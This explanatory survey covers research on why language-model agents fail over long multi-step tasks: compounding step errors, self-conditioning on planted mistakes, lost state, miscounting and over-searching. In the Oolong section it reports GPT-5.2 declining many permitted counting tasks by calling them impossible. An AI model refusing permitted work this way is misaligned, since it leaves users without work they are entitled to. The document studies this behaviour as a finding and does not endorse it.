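Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model makes a given update correctly, even if it started from a wrong total. The fourth and fifth updates therefore count as correct. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point, so this run counts as a failure from the third turn on. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level, usually 50%.

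### From step accuracy to horizon length

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets H steps right with probability p to the power H. The horizon for a success rate s is the H at which this probability equals s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. At 99% step accuracy, ln(p) is −0.01005 and the horizon is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model can complete tasks ten times as long. The illusion in the title is that such progress can look slow when measured on short tasks.

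The formula rests on two assumptions. Step accuracy stays the same throughout the task, whatever happened earlier, and the model never corrects a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate from turn to turn. They ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 100 times each. The models received one word per turn and had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of 99% would have delayed that drop until turn 69. A drop to 50% by turn 15 corresponds to an average step accuracy of only about 95.5%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that did just as well on the first step.

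*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) replaces the constant error rate with one that grows steadily with the number of steps. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, reaching 2% after 100 steps, the 50% horizon shrinks from 69 steps to about 54. The paper also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

### Which part of the step fails

When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up a word and adding two numbers separately, the models' accuracy stayed near perfect over long runs. When they supplied the numbers directly and asked only for the running total, accuracy declined slowly but stayed well above accuracy on the full task.

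The paper concludes that managing the total is the main source of error, but the results fit a slightly different explanation at least as well. Most of the loss appears only when the model has to look up a value and update the total at once, with no room to write the value down. The difficulty may lie in combining two tasks the model can do separately, rather than in remembering the total.

Around a tenth of answers broke the required format. The rate was higher for Qwen3-8B because it tried to write the whole sum (such as "39 + 51 = 90") where only the result belonged. A tenth is a small share for most tests, but here a single malformed answer ends a run's record of perfect steps.

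### Planting mistakes in the history

Step accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Both happen together in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues separated them by writing the model's earlier answers themselves, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Raising the share of wrong answers doesn't change the length, so any further drop must come from the mistakes.

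Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with a clean history, and it fell further as the planted error rate rose. Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still got worse as the planted errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They think it happens because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. However, the planted errors were only attributed to the model, which had not made them itself. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect with multiple-choice questions. Seven open models tended to repeat wrong answers planted at random in the conversation, and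 did so more as the wrong answers accumulated.

Evidence from programming also indicates that the content of the context matters, not only its length. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a small model did 6.1 percentage points worse when shown its own failed program than when it started afresh. Showing it a similar amount of correct code from other tasks did not hurt performance. The effect disappeared at seven billion parameters, so size may help more in programming than it does with running totals. However, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of a much larger model, GPT-5.2, being misled by its earlier replies.

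### Why thinking models largely escape

Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, behaved differently. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

Training may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the harness may delete their reasoning after each turn, so they start the next one without it. Sinha and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. A model that ignores its last total has to recompute it from the words still in the conversation. If these models did this, they avoided corrupted totals by not relying on a running total.

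Other remedies were less successful. Planted errors still worsened the performance of ordinary Gemma3 models when their histories included step-by-step reasoning. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped some of them at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked well, although it suits few real tasks. In this test, the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, whereas an agent handling a refund may need something the customer said at the start.

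### Wrong values that persist

A wrong total can also persist without causing new mistakes. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B numbered each record as it processed a 400-record ledger. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, probably because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total.

Serval then changed one number in the model's history to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. Each later step still counted as correct under the definition of step accuracy above.

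Repeating the true count before every message corrected the numbering within two steps in all 20 runs, much as restating known values helped GPT-5 in FuncBenchGen. A single correction was less reliable. In 15 runs where irrelevant text before each message had caused miscounting, it held for at least five steps in eight, and four of those eight later miscounted again.

Correcting the history is simple when the history is the only place where the total exists. With real tools, the wrong value may also be in a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied 319 AgentCE-Bench runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from that point, and measured how many of the next few values were right at the end:

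| What the new agent saw | Values right at the end |
|---|---|
| The unedited history | 50% |
| A history rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| The real history and a note with no information | 51% |
| The real history and a note identifying and correcting the error | 66% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value but also implied that nothing was left to fix, which may be why it did harm. These results suggest telling an agent about its mistakes, at least while their effects remain, whereas the planted-error experiment might suggest deleting the mistakes from its history.

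### Carrying values through real tool calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests a much longer chain with real calls. The agent computes MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a 32-character code. The calculation takes 196 dependent calls, and the agent must carry four large numbers from one round to the next. Exact tools do the arithmetic, so the agent can go wrong only by passing on a wrong value, skipping or repeating a call, or stopping early.

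With one provider, the open model gpt-oss-120b produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs it finished. By the horizon formula, a 62% success rate over 196 calls means the agent handled about 99.75% of calls correctly. Another 71 runs never produced a code, some because Pai and Xian abandoned them during development. Counting all of these as failures lowers the estimate to 99.2%. The most common new error was in moving the four numbers to their places for the next round.

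The success rate collapsed when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, but the Qwen3 thinking models had still succeeded without theirs. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a model can recalculate a sum from a list of words fairly quickly but can't easily redo dozens of rounds of MD5.

### How many additions in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The results for 2025 models were:

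| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not manage more than six. There seem to be no published results on this task for newer models.

The 80% threshold is stricter than the usual 50%, so these lengths are shorter than the models' horizons as usually defined. If step accuracy were constant, GPT-5's 2,176 steps would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and a 50% horizon of roughly 6,800 steps. The smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences, because Sinha and colleagues ran these models only 20 to 50 times, which gives a standard error of six to nine percentage points near the threshold.

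A long list in a single turn is also a different test from many short turns, because with the list the model never reads its own earlier answers and can add the numbers in any order or in groups. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with small matrices to multiply, which must be kept in order, written reasoning again made much longer chains possible.

### When every update stays visible

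People often describe these failures as a limit of working memory, by analogy with keeping score in one's head. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a probe around that analogy. In one item, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol then gives Leo 2 points, and Leo loses 2 and then 3. The model must reply with only Leo's final score, 12. The prompt says that the model cannot look back at the starting scores, but they remain in its context along with every update.

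Hou and colleagues found that eighteen models answered 84.9% of single additions and subtractions correctly, but only 31.7% of the items with three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than two items in 20 right. When allowed to write out their steps, the models answered 88.0% of the items with three to seven updates correctly.

The low scores partly reflect the limit of 16 tokens per reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14, because most of their replies reached the limit before giving an answer. With 512 tokens and the original instruction, each model ended all 60 replies with the right number. They had ignored the request for a bare number, which is a failure to follow instructions and not evidence about their memory.

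Other models did have trouble with the updates themselves. In a further test, each question asked for the final scores of one, two or four people. Llama-3.3-70B answered 53 of 60 questions correctly when the updates affected only other people, but 4 of 60 when the updates affected the people being asked about. So the model could find numbers in the prompt but could not reliably update them without writing out the steps.

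Even this doesn't establish a memory failure. Since everything stays visible, a model can either update the score as it reads or add up all the changes at the end, and Hou and colleagues point out that you can't tell which it did from the final answer. The probe also doesn't clearly predict tool use better than single-step arithmetic does. Across the 18 models, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.449 with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool calling. The correlation for single-step arithmetic was 0.716, though with so few models the difference could be chance.

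*Parsing the Stream* (2026) distinguishes keeping a running total from calculating it at the end, using agent tasks with 120 linked steps. All ten runs succeeded when the harness maintained the totals and showed them to the agent, even when the full history was also present. When the harness showed every value but no totals, four of ten runs succeeded, and the other six failed in the final arithmetic.

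### Finding the evidence in tool logs

Real tool results are much longer than a list of scores. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates logs of a guessing game in which a player searches for a hidden item, using tools that list the items with given attributes. After each wrong guess, the game reports how the guess compares with the target. The tested model reads a finished log of 32,000 to 4 million tokens and answers questions about it, rather than playing the game itself.

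The logs come in two formats. In the concise format, a tool returns only the items that match all the requested attributes, so a log of a given length covers hundreds of turns. In the verbose format, it returns a full list for each attribute, and the log has fewer but much longer turns. Fang and colleagues also calculated how much text a model must go through to find the evidence for one answer. For GPT-4.1, with logs of 128,000 tokens, they found:

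| Format | Question is about | Text needed, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | The game's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | The game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | The tools' results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | The tools' results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Total length was the same in every row, so length alone can't explain the differences. Accuracy falls as the amount of necessary text grows, but four averages from one model are weak evidence for a general rule. The questions also differ, since some ask for duplicates in a tool's output and others ask for a calculation over the game's replies. The model can fail to find the evidence or combine it incorrectly without losing a value it was already tracking.

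Half of the logs use Pokémon characters, and the other half replace every name and attribute with a code such as "Item_84". When asked to identify the hidden item, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter Pokémon logs, while nearly all models scored close to zero on the coded ones. When the names are familiar, models can apparently guess from what they learned in training, so a score on the Pokémon logs overstates how well they keep track of the clues.

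### When the value has left the context

Many agents also save information outside the context and fetch it later. An external memory system usually summarizes a conversation, stores the summary and retrieves what seems relevant to a new question. A value can therefore be lost before the model needs it.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks designed to strain each of these operations. One task has a short essay in which Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The model must later answer whether he would draw one after meditating. If the system has stored only that Sylas draws maps, the model will probably say yes.

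The same language model, GPT-5-mini, answers the questions and then judges what went wrong. As judge, it compares the essay's facts with everything in the store and everything the system retrieved. It checks in order whether any trace of the fact is in the store, whether the essential details survived, whether the system retrieved them, and whether the answer used them correctly. The first check that fails determines the label. For the maps, the label is a summary failure. People checked a sample of 100 questions and found that the judge assigned the right label 98.4% of the time.

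Garg and colleagues tested four systems: Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. Most failures came from summarizing or retrieving. Storage failures were rare except in Mem0, which often failed to save all the details of a long text. Their rarity may be partly due to the labeling, because a fact passes the storage check even if the system has attached it to the wrong person. The answering model seldom misused the facts it received. Giving the memory systems a stronger internal model brought little improvement.

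A system that saved everything word for word made no summary errors, but it had more trouble collecting facts scattered over several conversations. In AgentLongBench, specialized memory systems mostly did worse than the same model reading the whole log, probably because solving the puzzle requires every clue and the systems discard some.

In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) show how to confirm that a missing value caused an error. Their harness clears the context after each step and passes on only a few recent results. On steps that needed a result no longer available, four models averaged 11.3% accuracy. Restoring the result raised this to 100%, while inserting an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%. In one run of 64 additions, the model made no arithmetic mistakes, but 19 errors occurred where an input was missing and 26 where it correctly added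 a number that was already wrong.

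## Counting and combining many results wrongly

When an agent's context holds every item it needs, it can combine them at the end instead of keeping a running total, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose 40 of 200 customer messages complain about late delivery, and an agent has to count them. If it answers 39, it may have overlooked one complaint, misclassified one, or found all 40 and miscounted them.

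A tester can remove each of these sources of a wrong total with a different change to the task:

| Source of the wrong total | Direction of the error | Change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | Too low | Put every item in the prompt |
| Misjudged item | Too low or too high | Label every item in advance |
| Wrong arithmetic | Too low or too high | Have a program do the counting |

The directions hold for counts and for sums of positive amounts. Counting an item twice is an arithmetic error that makes the total too high. The first change is the least reliable, because a model can overlook an item that is in its prompt. If the agent also lists the messages it counted, a program can compare that list with the correct one and find the source of the error directly.

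### Many items that are easy to judge

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) designed the *OOLONG* benchmark so that misjudged items should be rare. For its synthetic half, they took ten existing collections of short labelled texts, such as text messages marked as spam or genuine and news headlines sorted by topic. They kept two for development and used eight for the test.

One mislabelled text can spoil the answers to many questions, so two modest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, labelled every text, and a text was dropped if both disagreed with its existing label. One dropped text was a review begging for a fix to a crashing app, which had been labelled positive. The filter removed at most 0.635% of any collection.

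A program makes each input by picking a random mix of labels, drawing texts to match it, and giving each text a date and a user number. Because the mix is random, a model can't guess the answer from how common spam usually is. The program adds texts until they fill about 95% of the target length, which ranges from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. A headline with its date and user number takes about 90 tokens, so an input of 8,000 tokens (8K) holds roughly 85 headlines and one of 128K holds nearly 1,400.

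The questions come in three types:

- Counting questions concern the whole input, for example which label is most common or how many texts are spam.
- User questions add a condition on the user number, for example which of two users sent more spam.
- Timeline questions depend on dates, for example whether spam was more common before or after a given day.

Oolong puts the whole input in one prompt, and the model calls no tools. It therefore tests whether the model can read a long input, as an agent must do after it has fetched everything.

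An answer that is a label, date, user or comparison scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A numerical answer scores 0.75 to the power of its error, so being off by one scores 0.75, off by three scores 0.42, and off by ten scores 0.06.

### The fall with length

Scores on the synthetic half, out of 100, were:

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.94 | 87.61 | 81.94 | 70.55 | 62.42 |
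| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 84.45 | 76.12 | 61.24 | 46.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 62.75 | 55.67 | 50.04 | 48.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.80 | 53.95 | 47.32 | 35.31 | 23.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.94 | 13.65 | 12.91 | 13.20 | 11.87 |

Part of the drop in scores comes from the scoring rule, which uses the absolute error. Suppose a model's counts are always 5% off and a quarter of the headlines are about sport. In an 8K input, its count of sport headlines is off by about one and scores 0.75. In a 128K input, the count is off by about 17 and scores less than 0.01. This affects only the questions with numerical answers. Each column also covers only 16 different inputs, with 25 questions per input, so small differences between models mean little.

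To test whether the models were misjudging texts, Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to each one. Scores rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points for the four models tested this way. The gain did not consistently grow with input length, as it should have if misjudged texts caused scores to fall on longer inputs. The small GPT-5-nano also gained no more than GPT-5. Some user and timeline questions, such as which user appears most often, need no labels, so the average understates the gain on the rest. Even so, labelling is clearly not the main difficulty. The experiment does not show whether the models overlooked texts or added them up wrongly, since they could do either with the labels in the prompt.

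### Scores for answers that never came

DeepSeek-R1's poor results in the table may reflect unfinished responses more than an inability to count. Bertsch and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, examine 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and 56.3% contained no answer. About three quarters ended mid-sentence. DeepSeek-R1 apparently tried to label every text before deciding which ones mattered, and ran out of room.

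Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit on 45% of the questions at 256K but on only 11.8% at 512K. The reason is unclear. GPT-5.2 instead failed by calling the task impossible and declining to do it. At 256K it attempted 32% of the questions and answered 52.8% of those correctly, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and answered 44.5% of those correctly. GPT-5.2's lower overall score therefore doesn't show that it counts worse than GPT-5, although it may have attempted the easier questions.

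A missing answer scores zero, just like a badly wrong total, so a benchmark meant to isolate aggregation errors should report the share of questions answered separately from the accuracy on those questions. More reasoning does not reliably fix aggregation errors. Setting GPT-5-nano to reason harder improved its scores on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64K.

### Totals that are all too low

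A wrong total can give evidence of what caused the error. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated phone apps, where the agent taps and scrolls like a person. One task in a simulated Amazon app asks for the combined price of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The correct total is 3,118.98, but no agent found it. Their answers clustered at lower figures such as 2,868.98, 1,848.98 and 1,698.98.

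The three reported totals were too low by exactly 250, 1,270 and 1,420, and all had the correct 98 cents. Careless addition would probably have produced some totals that were too high. The agents probably left out or replaced whole items and added the remaining prices correctly.

Feng and colleagues attribute the error to agents deciding before they had seen the whole list, which fits a phone screen that shows only part of a cart at a time. But an agent that scrolled through the entire cart and then picked the wrong three items would also have answered too low, because the correct answer uses the three highest prices. The trace could settle this by showing whether the expensive items ever appeared on the screen. A question about the total of the whole cart would avoid the ambiguity because the agent would not need to rank the prices.

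Misreading prices seems an unlikely cause. Feng and colleagues checked by hand every step of three agents' failed numerical tasks in JD, another simulated shopping app. They found one misread value in 1,287 steps and concluded that almost all the failures arose in reasoning. That conclusion may be too broad, because an agent that stopped scrolling halfway down a list would miss the remaining items without misreading anything. Arithmetic itself was not unusually hard for the best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 55.56% of the tasks involving a calculation and 50.27% of all tasks.

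### Near-right counts without the evidence

The opposite mistake is to treat a nearly correct count as proof that the agent found the items. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded both the share of the evidence each method retrieved and the error in its count. One example question is how many papers in a collection apply to the legal domain. In the larger version of their benchmark, 178 of the collection's 16,294 passages contain relevant evidence.

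Zhu and colleagues tested ten existing methods with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The best of them, HippoRAG, retrieved only 9.2% of the evidence, and its counts were off by an average of 46% of the true number. Many of these methods fetch a fixed number of the best-matching passages, which suits a question with one answer but not a request to find every case. The new method that Zhu and colleagues propose retrieved 21.1% of the evidence, but its counts were off by 86%.

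The method that found more than twice as much evidence therefore had a much larger error. Many of the correct counts are five or less, so a method that finds almost nothing and guesses a small number will often come close. This is the same shortcut as estimating twelve invoices from three, and it can be detected only by checking the list of retrieved evidence. A partly correct count deserves little credit on questions like these unless the agent can name the items.

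### Chains that fork and merge

In real use, agents usually have to fetch several different pieces of information and combine them. *The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,400 generated tasks. Each task gives the agent a starting Wikipedia article and a riddle that describes a series of steps without naming the pages or tools. The agent has 19 tools, including ones for searching the web, finding coordinates and running code, and must answer with a single digit.

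In 800 of the tasks, the steps form a straight chain. The other 600 contain forks, where one result feeds two branches that later merge. In an invented example, the agent reads an article to identify a town. One branch looks up the town's elevation, 312 metres, and the other counts its museums, 14. The agent then adds the two numbers to get 326 and answers with the last digit, 6. If it identifies the wrong town, both branches use the wrong town.

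To build a task, a language model plans a route through linked articles. A program then fills in the tool calls, tests them on the live services, inserts any forks, and computes the answer. Finally, a language model writes the riddle, and the generator keeps the task only if the riddle implies the same digit as the computed answer.

Kim and colleagues report three measures. Finish-line accuracy is the share of tasks with the right digit, for which random guessing would give 10%. The pit-stop visit rate is the share of required Wikipedia pages that the agent fetched. The roadblock completion rate is the share of tool steps for which the agent called every expected tool. They ran three coding agents with different models, with these results in percent:

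| Agent and model | Right digit, straight | Right digit, forked | Pages, straight | Pages, forked | Tool steps, straight | Tool steps, forked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 52.9 | 38.7 | 64.3 | 71.6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 31.7 | 60.3 | 43.0 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 | 30.7 | 55.9 | 37.5 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4 | 31.2 | 29.5 | 58.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
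| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4-mini | 26.1 | 28.7 | 50.0 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 32.6 |

Codex CLI with the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 3.1% on the straight chains, which is worse than chance, because it wrote an answer within the ten-minute limit in only 5% of runs. DeepSeek-R1's unfinished replies confound its results in the same way.

### Is finding pages harder than using tools?

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents use tools well but navigate badly. Results on the forked tasks support this for four of the five combinations in the table, but on straight chains only the top two completed a smaller share of page visits than of tool steps. The share of page visits completed fell by 14 to 18 points from straight to forked tasks, while the share of tool steps barely changed. The forked tasks are also longer, averaging 22.1 steps rather than 15.0, so the extra length may explain the drop as much as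 the forks do.

The tool rate is also less strict than the page rate, because an agent completes a tool step by calling the right tools, even with the wrong inputs. In one run, the agent visited only one of 14 required pages but scored 100% on tools because it called all the right ones, though for the wrong places. The page rate gives no credit to an agent that finds a fact without visiting the required page. In 14% to 21% of the forked runs, depending on the agent, the agent answered correctly after visiting fewer than 30% of the required pages, often because it had worked out from the riddle what to pass to the tools.

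Kim and colleagues also sorted the failures of Codex CLI with GPT-5.4-mini on straight chains. Navigation errors made up 30.9% of all runs, tool errors 8.6% and computation errors 27.4%. A run counts as a navigation error if the agent missed more than half the pages, whatever else it did wrong, and only the remaining runs can count as tool errors. As with FuncBenchGen's four error types, this fixed order makes the first category larger and the second smaller. Across all runs, this agent's two rates were almost equal.

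The computation errors are the most relevant to combining results. Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 often got the wrong digit even after completing most of the pages and tool steps. It completed at least 80% of both in 199 straight tasks, and got the right digit in 50.3% of them. It met the same threshold in 60 forked tasks, and got the right digit in 31.7% of them.

Kim and colleagues describe many of these failures as errors in the final calculation, but one wrong input is usually enough to change the last digit. In one of their examples, the agent visited every page, called every tool and got 88% of the intermediate values right, then answered 3 instead of 5. They say that it put the right values in the wrong places in the calculation, but a single wrong value could have had the same effect. Unlike the cart totals, the last digit also can't be used to trace the source of an error. In the town example,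 a sum that is too low by one gives 5, while a sum that is too low by ten gives 6, the correct digit, and passes. The generator has already computed the full sum, so scoring it as well as the digit would preserve evidence of the error's source without extra work.

### When a program does the counting

In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) removed the arithmetic and looked at which errors remained. They used a script to generate 645 questions about the logs of 66 earlier agent runs, 30 in simulated homes and 36 in software projects. A typical question asks how many times the agent ran a shell command up to a given step. The script reads both the answer and the exact set of steps that count towards it from the raw log.

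One experiment compared two systems that both use Qwen3-32B to answer questions. The first selects up to 26,000 tokens from the log and shows them to the model. The second also has a model write a short specification of what to count, such as a range of steps and a type of action. A program then finds the matching entries in a table of all the steps, counts them and adds the result to the prompt. Accuracy was 82.8% with the first system and 93.8% with the second.

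This gain of 11 points understates the effect of counting by program, because the first system already had a simple counter that switched on when a question contained the words "how many times". With that wording, it correctly answered 100% of the home questions about a complete log and 97.2% of the software ones. When the same questions used "how often" instead, the counter stayed off and accuracy fell to 46.7% on the home questions and 8.3% on the software ones. The second system scored 100% and 97.2% with either wording.

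Models also miscounted when they could see every relevant step. For 20 of the home logs, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the log itself. It answered all the questions correctly when they covered an average of 14 events, 85% when they covered 27 and 80% when they covered 53. The total drop amounts to four logs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B declined less, from 95% to 90%, so the rate of decline is uncertain. When every relevant step was visible, the wrong counts were mostly too high, unlike the cart totals, which were mostly too low. Overcounting would be expected if the model has all the items but counts some twice or includes some that don't belong.

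Missing items lowered accuracy far more. None of the software logs fit in the context in full, and when the model read the shortened logs directly, it counted shell commands correctly only 3.7% of the time.

Asking the model to list every relevant step before counting was a weak substitute for counting with a program. On 630 questions from AMA-Bench, the source of the logs, the instruction barely changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy. It raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 68.9% to 74.0%, slightly above the 73.0% that model reached with the program's counts. But on the 37 questions that involved more than 100 events, gpt-oss-120b scored 18.9% with the instruction and 62.2% with the program's counts.

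### Counting the wrong things exactly

When a program does the counting, the main remaining difficulty is specifying what to count. Some questions ask how often the agent created, edited or added to a particular file. In 21 of 36 such cases, the model's specification also included viewing the file. Accuracy across the 36 cases was 75.0%, compared with 97.2% when a correct specification was written by hand. Other questions ask how many commands ended with an error code. The table of steps does not record those codes, so even the best available specification selected the wrong events. Excluding these error-code questions, accuracy with correct specifications was 99.2%.

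These results seem to conflict with Oolong, where supplying the labels hardly helped, because the two experiments removed different sources of error. Bertsch and colleagues had already filtered out the texts that were hard to judge, so most of the remaining errors came from overlooking or miscounting. Yang and colleagues removed the counting, which left mostly misjudgments about which events belonged in the total.

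Their review of errors on the AMA-Bench questions fits this explanation. Of 148 answers marked wrong when the prompt included the program's results, none were due to errors in the program's execution. The largest group, 51, came from faulty specifications, most of which selected the wrong events, as when a search for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". In 26 of the 51, the question was ambiguous and the model's reading was defensible but differed from the reference answer. Another 42 answers were right, but the reference or the grader was wrong. The generated questions largely avoid wrong references and grading errors because their answers come straight from the log.

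Accuracy on the generated questions was lower when the model could write any Python program (86.2%) than when it chose from a fixed set of operations (93.8%). The programs could have read the error codes in the full log, but none of the 36 written for that question did.

A model can still answer wrongly when a program gives it the correct count. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, the program's help raised accuracy from 70.1% to 83.1%. But on the longest counts in the 20 fully visible home logs, the model answered 75% correctly with the program's result and 90% correctly from the log alone. In every error made with the program's result, the model had recounted the steps itself instead of using the program's count.

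## Searching on after judging the results useless

An agent can draw the right conclusion from its results and still not act on it. For example, it may notice that a search tool keeps returning irrelevant text, yet go on searching until it runs out of calls. This looks like over-iteration, but a search that finds nothing may still have been worth making, since one useless result may only mean that the query was badly worded.

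Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by measuring excess searching over many questions at once. When they raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, the model's accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while the cost per correct answer kept rising. This average shows that some searches were wasted, but not which ones, or whether the agent could have known they were wasted. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, compared agents' actions with their own judgments of each result.

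### A search tool that fails on schedule

The questions come from HotpotQA, and each needs facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain those facts, and the agent can search only these ten. It can search for an article, look up a keyword in the article it has open, or finish with an answer. The harness allows eight actions, including the answer.

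The harness simulates a tool failure by replacing the result with a paragraph that belongs to another question, without an error message. Zhang and colleagues use six patterns: the tool works throughout; fails throughout; fails the first one, two or three times and then recovers; or works twice and then fails for good. An agent does badly if it abandons the tool at the first useless result when the tool would have recovered, or if it keeps using the tool after it has failed for good. The main score averages success over all six patterns.

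At each step, the researchers record the agent's judgment, beliefs and action separately. To get the judgment, they copy the conversation, ask the model on the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and discard the copy so the question can't influence the run. To get the beliefs, they use another copy to ask the model for its chance of success if it continues and if it answers now. They read the action from the trace. For some runs, the harness also forces an answer on a copy to test whether answering at that point would have worked.

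### Comparing runs at the same step

Suppose the tool fails throughout. One agent answers at its sixth action, whatever it has seen. Another answers after judging five results in a row useless, which also happens at its sixth action. Both answer with the same information, so success on this pattern can't distinguish them. An agent that waits until its eighth and last action will probably do about as well, since two more useless results add no information.

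Checking whether agents answer more often late in a run doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of evidence, because when the tool fails from the start, every step adds another useless result. Zhang and colleagues had planned to use such a measure, the chance of answering after four or five failed results minus the chance after one or two. In simulations, the agent that always answers at its sixth action scored +0.50, and the agent that counts five useless results scored +0.44.

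Their time-matched contrast instead compares two kinds of run at the same step. In one kind, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the other, it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Four invented agents might behave as follows at their sixth action:

| Agent's habit | Answers after five useless results | Answers if only the second result was useful | Difference |
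|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at its sixth action | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Waits for its last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1.00 |
| Answers mainly when it has found something | 10% | 40% | −0.30 |

The full measure makes this comparison after three, four, five and six results and takes a weighted average of the differences. A step with n runs of one kind and m of the other has a weight of nm/(n + m), so it has little effect on the average if there are few runs of either kind. For example, if the difference is −0.10 after four results, with 100 and 50 runs, and +0.40 after five, with 80 and 40 runs, the weights are 33.3 and 26.7, and the contrast is +0.12. Even an agent that always followed the five-result rule would score well below 1, because it would not answer in either kind of run after three or four results. The measure leaves out the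 last action, when every agent must answer or fail.

### Accurate judgments, few answers

When the tool was failing, every model whose judgments Zhang and colleagues recorded called 97% to 100% of the results useless. Most models also usually recognized useful results. When a search first returned a paragraph with needed facts, they called it useful 77% to 98% of the time. But Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, and Search-R1, a model trained to search, called 89% of all genuine results useless.

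Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise searched until the budget ran out. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 of 282, Qwen3-8B 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five such results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but when left to continue it answered only one of them. The three models with seven or eight billion parameters were right 15% to 17% of the time when made to answer then, and at most 7% when left to continue.

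Overoptimism about further searching doesn't explain why the models keep searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B reported at 595 points that answering now was the better choice, but answered at only 32 of them. These are self-reports, though, and may have little to do with how a model chooses its next action.

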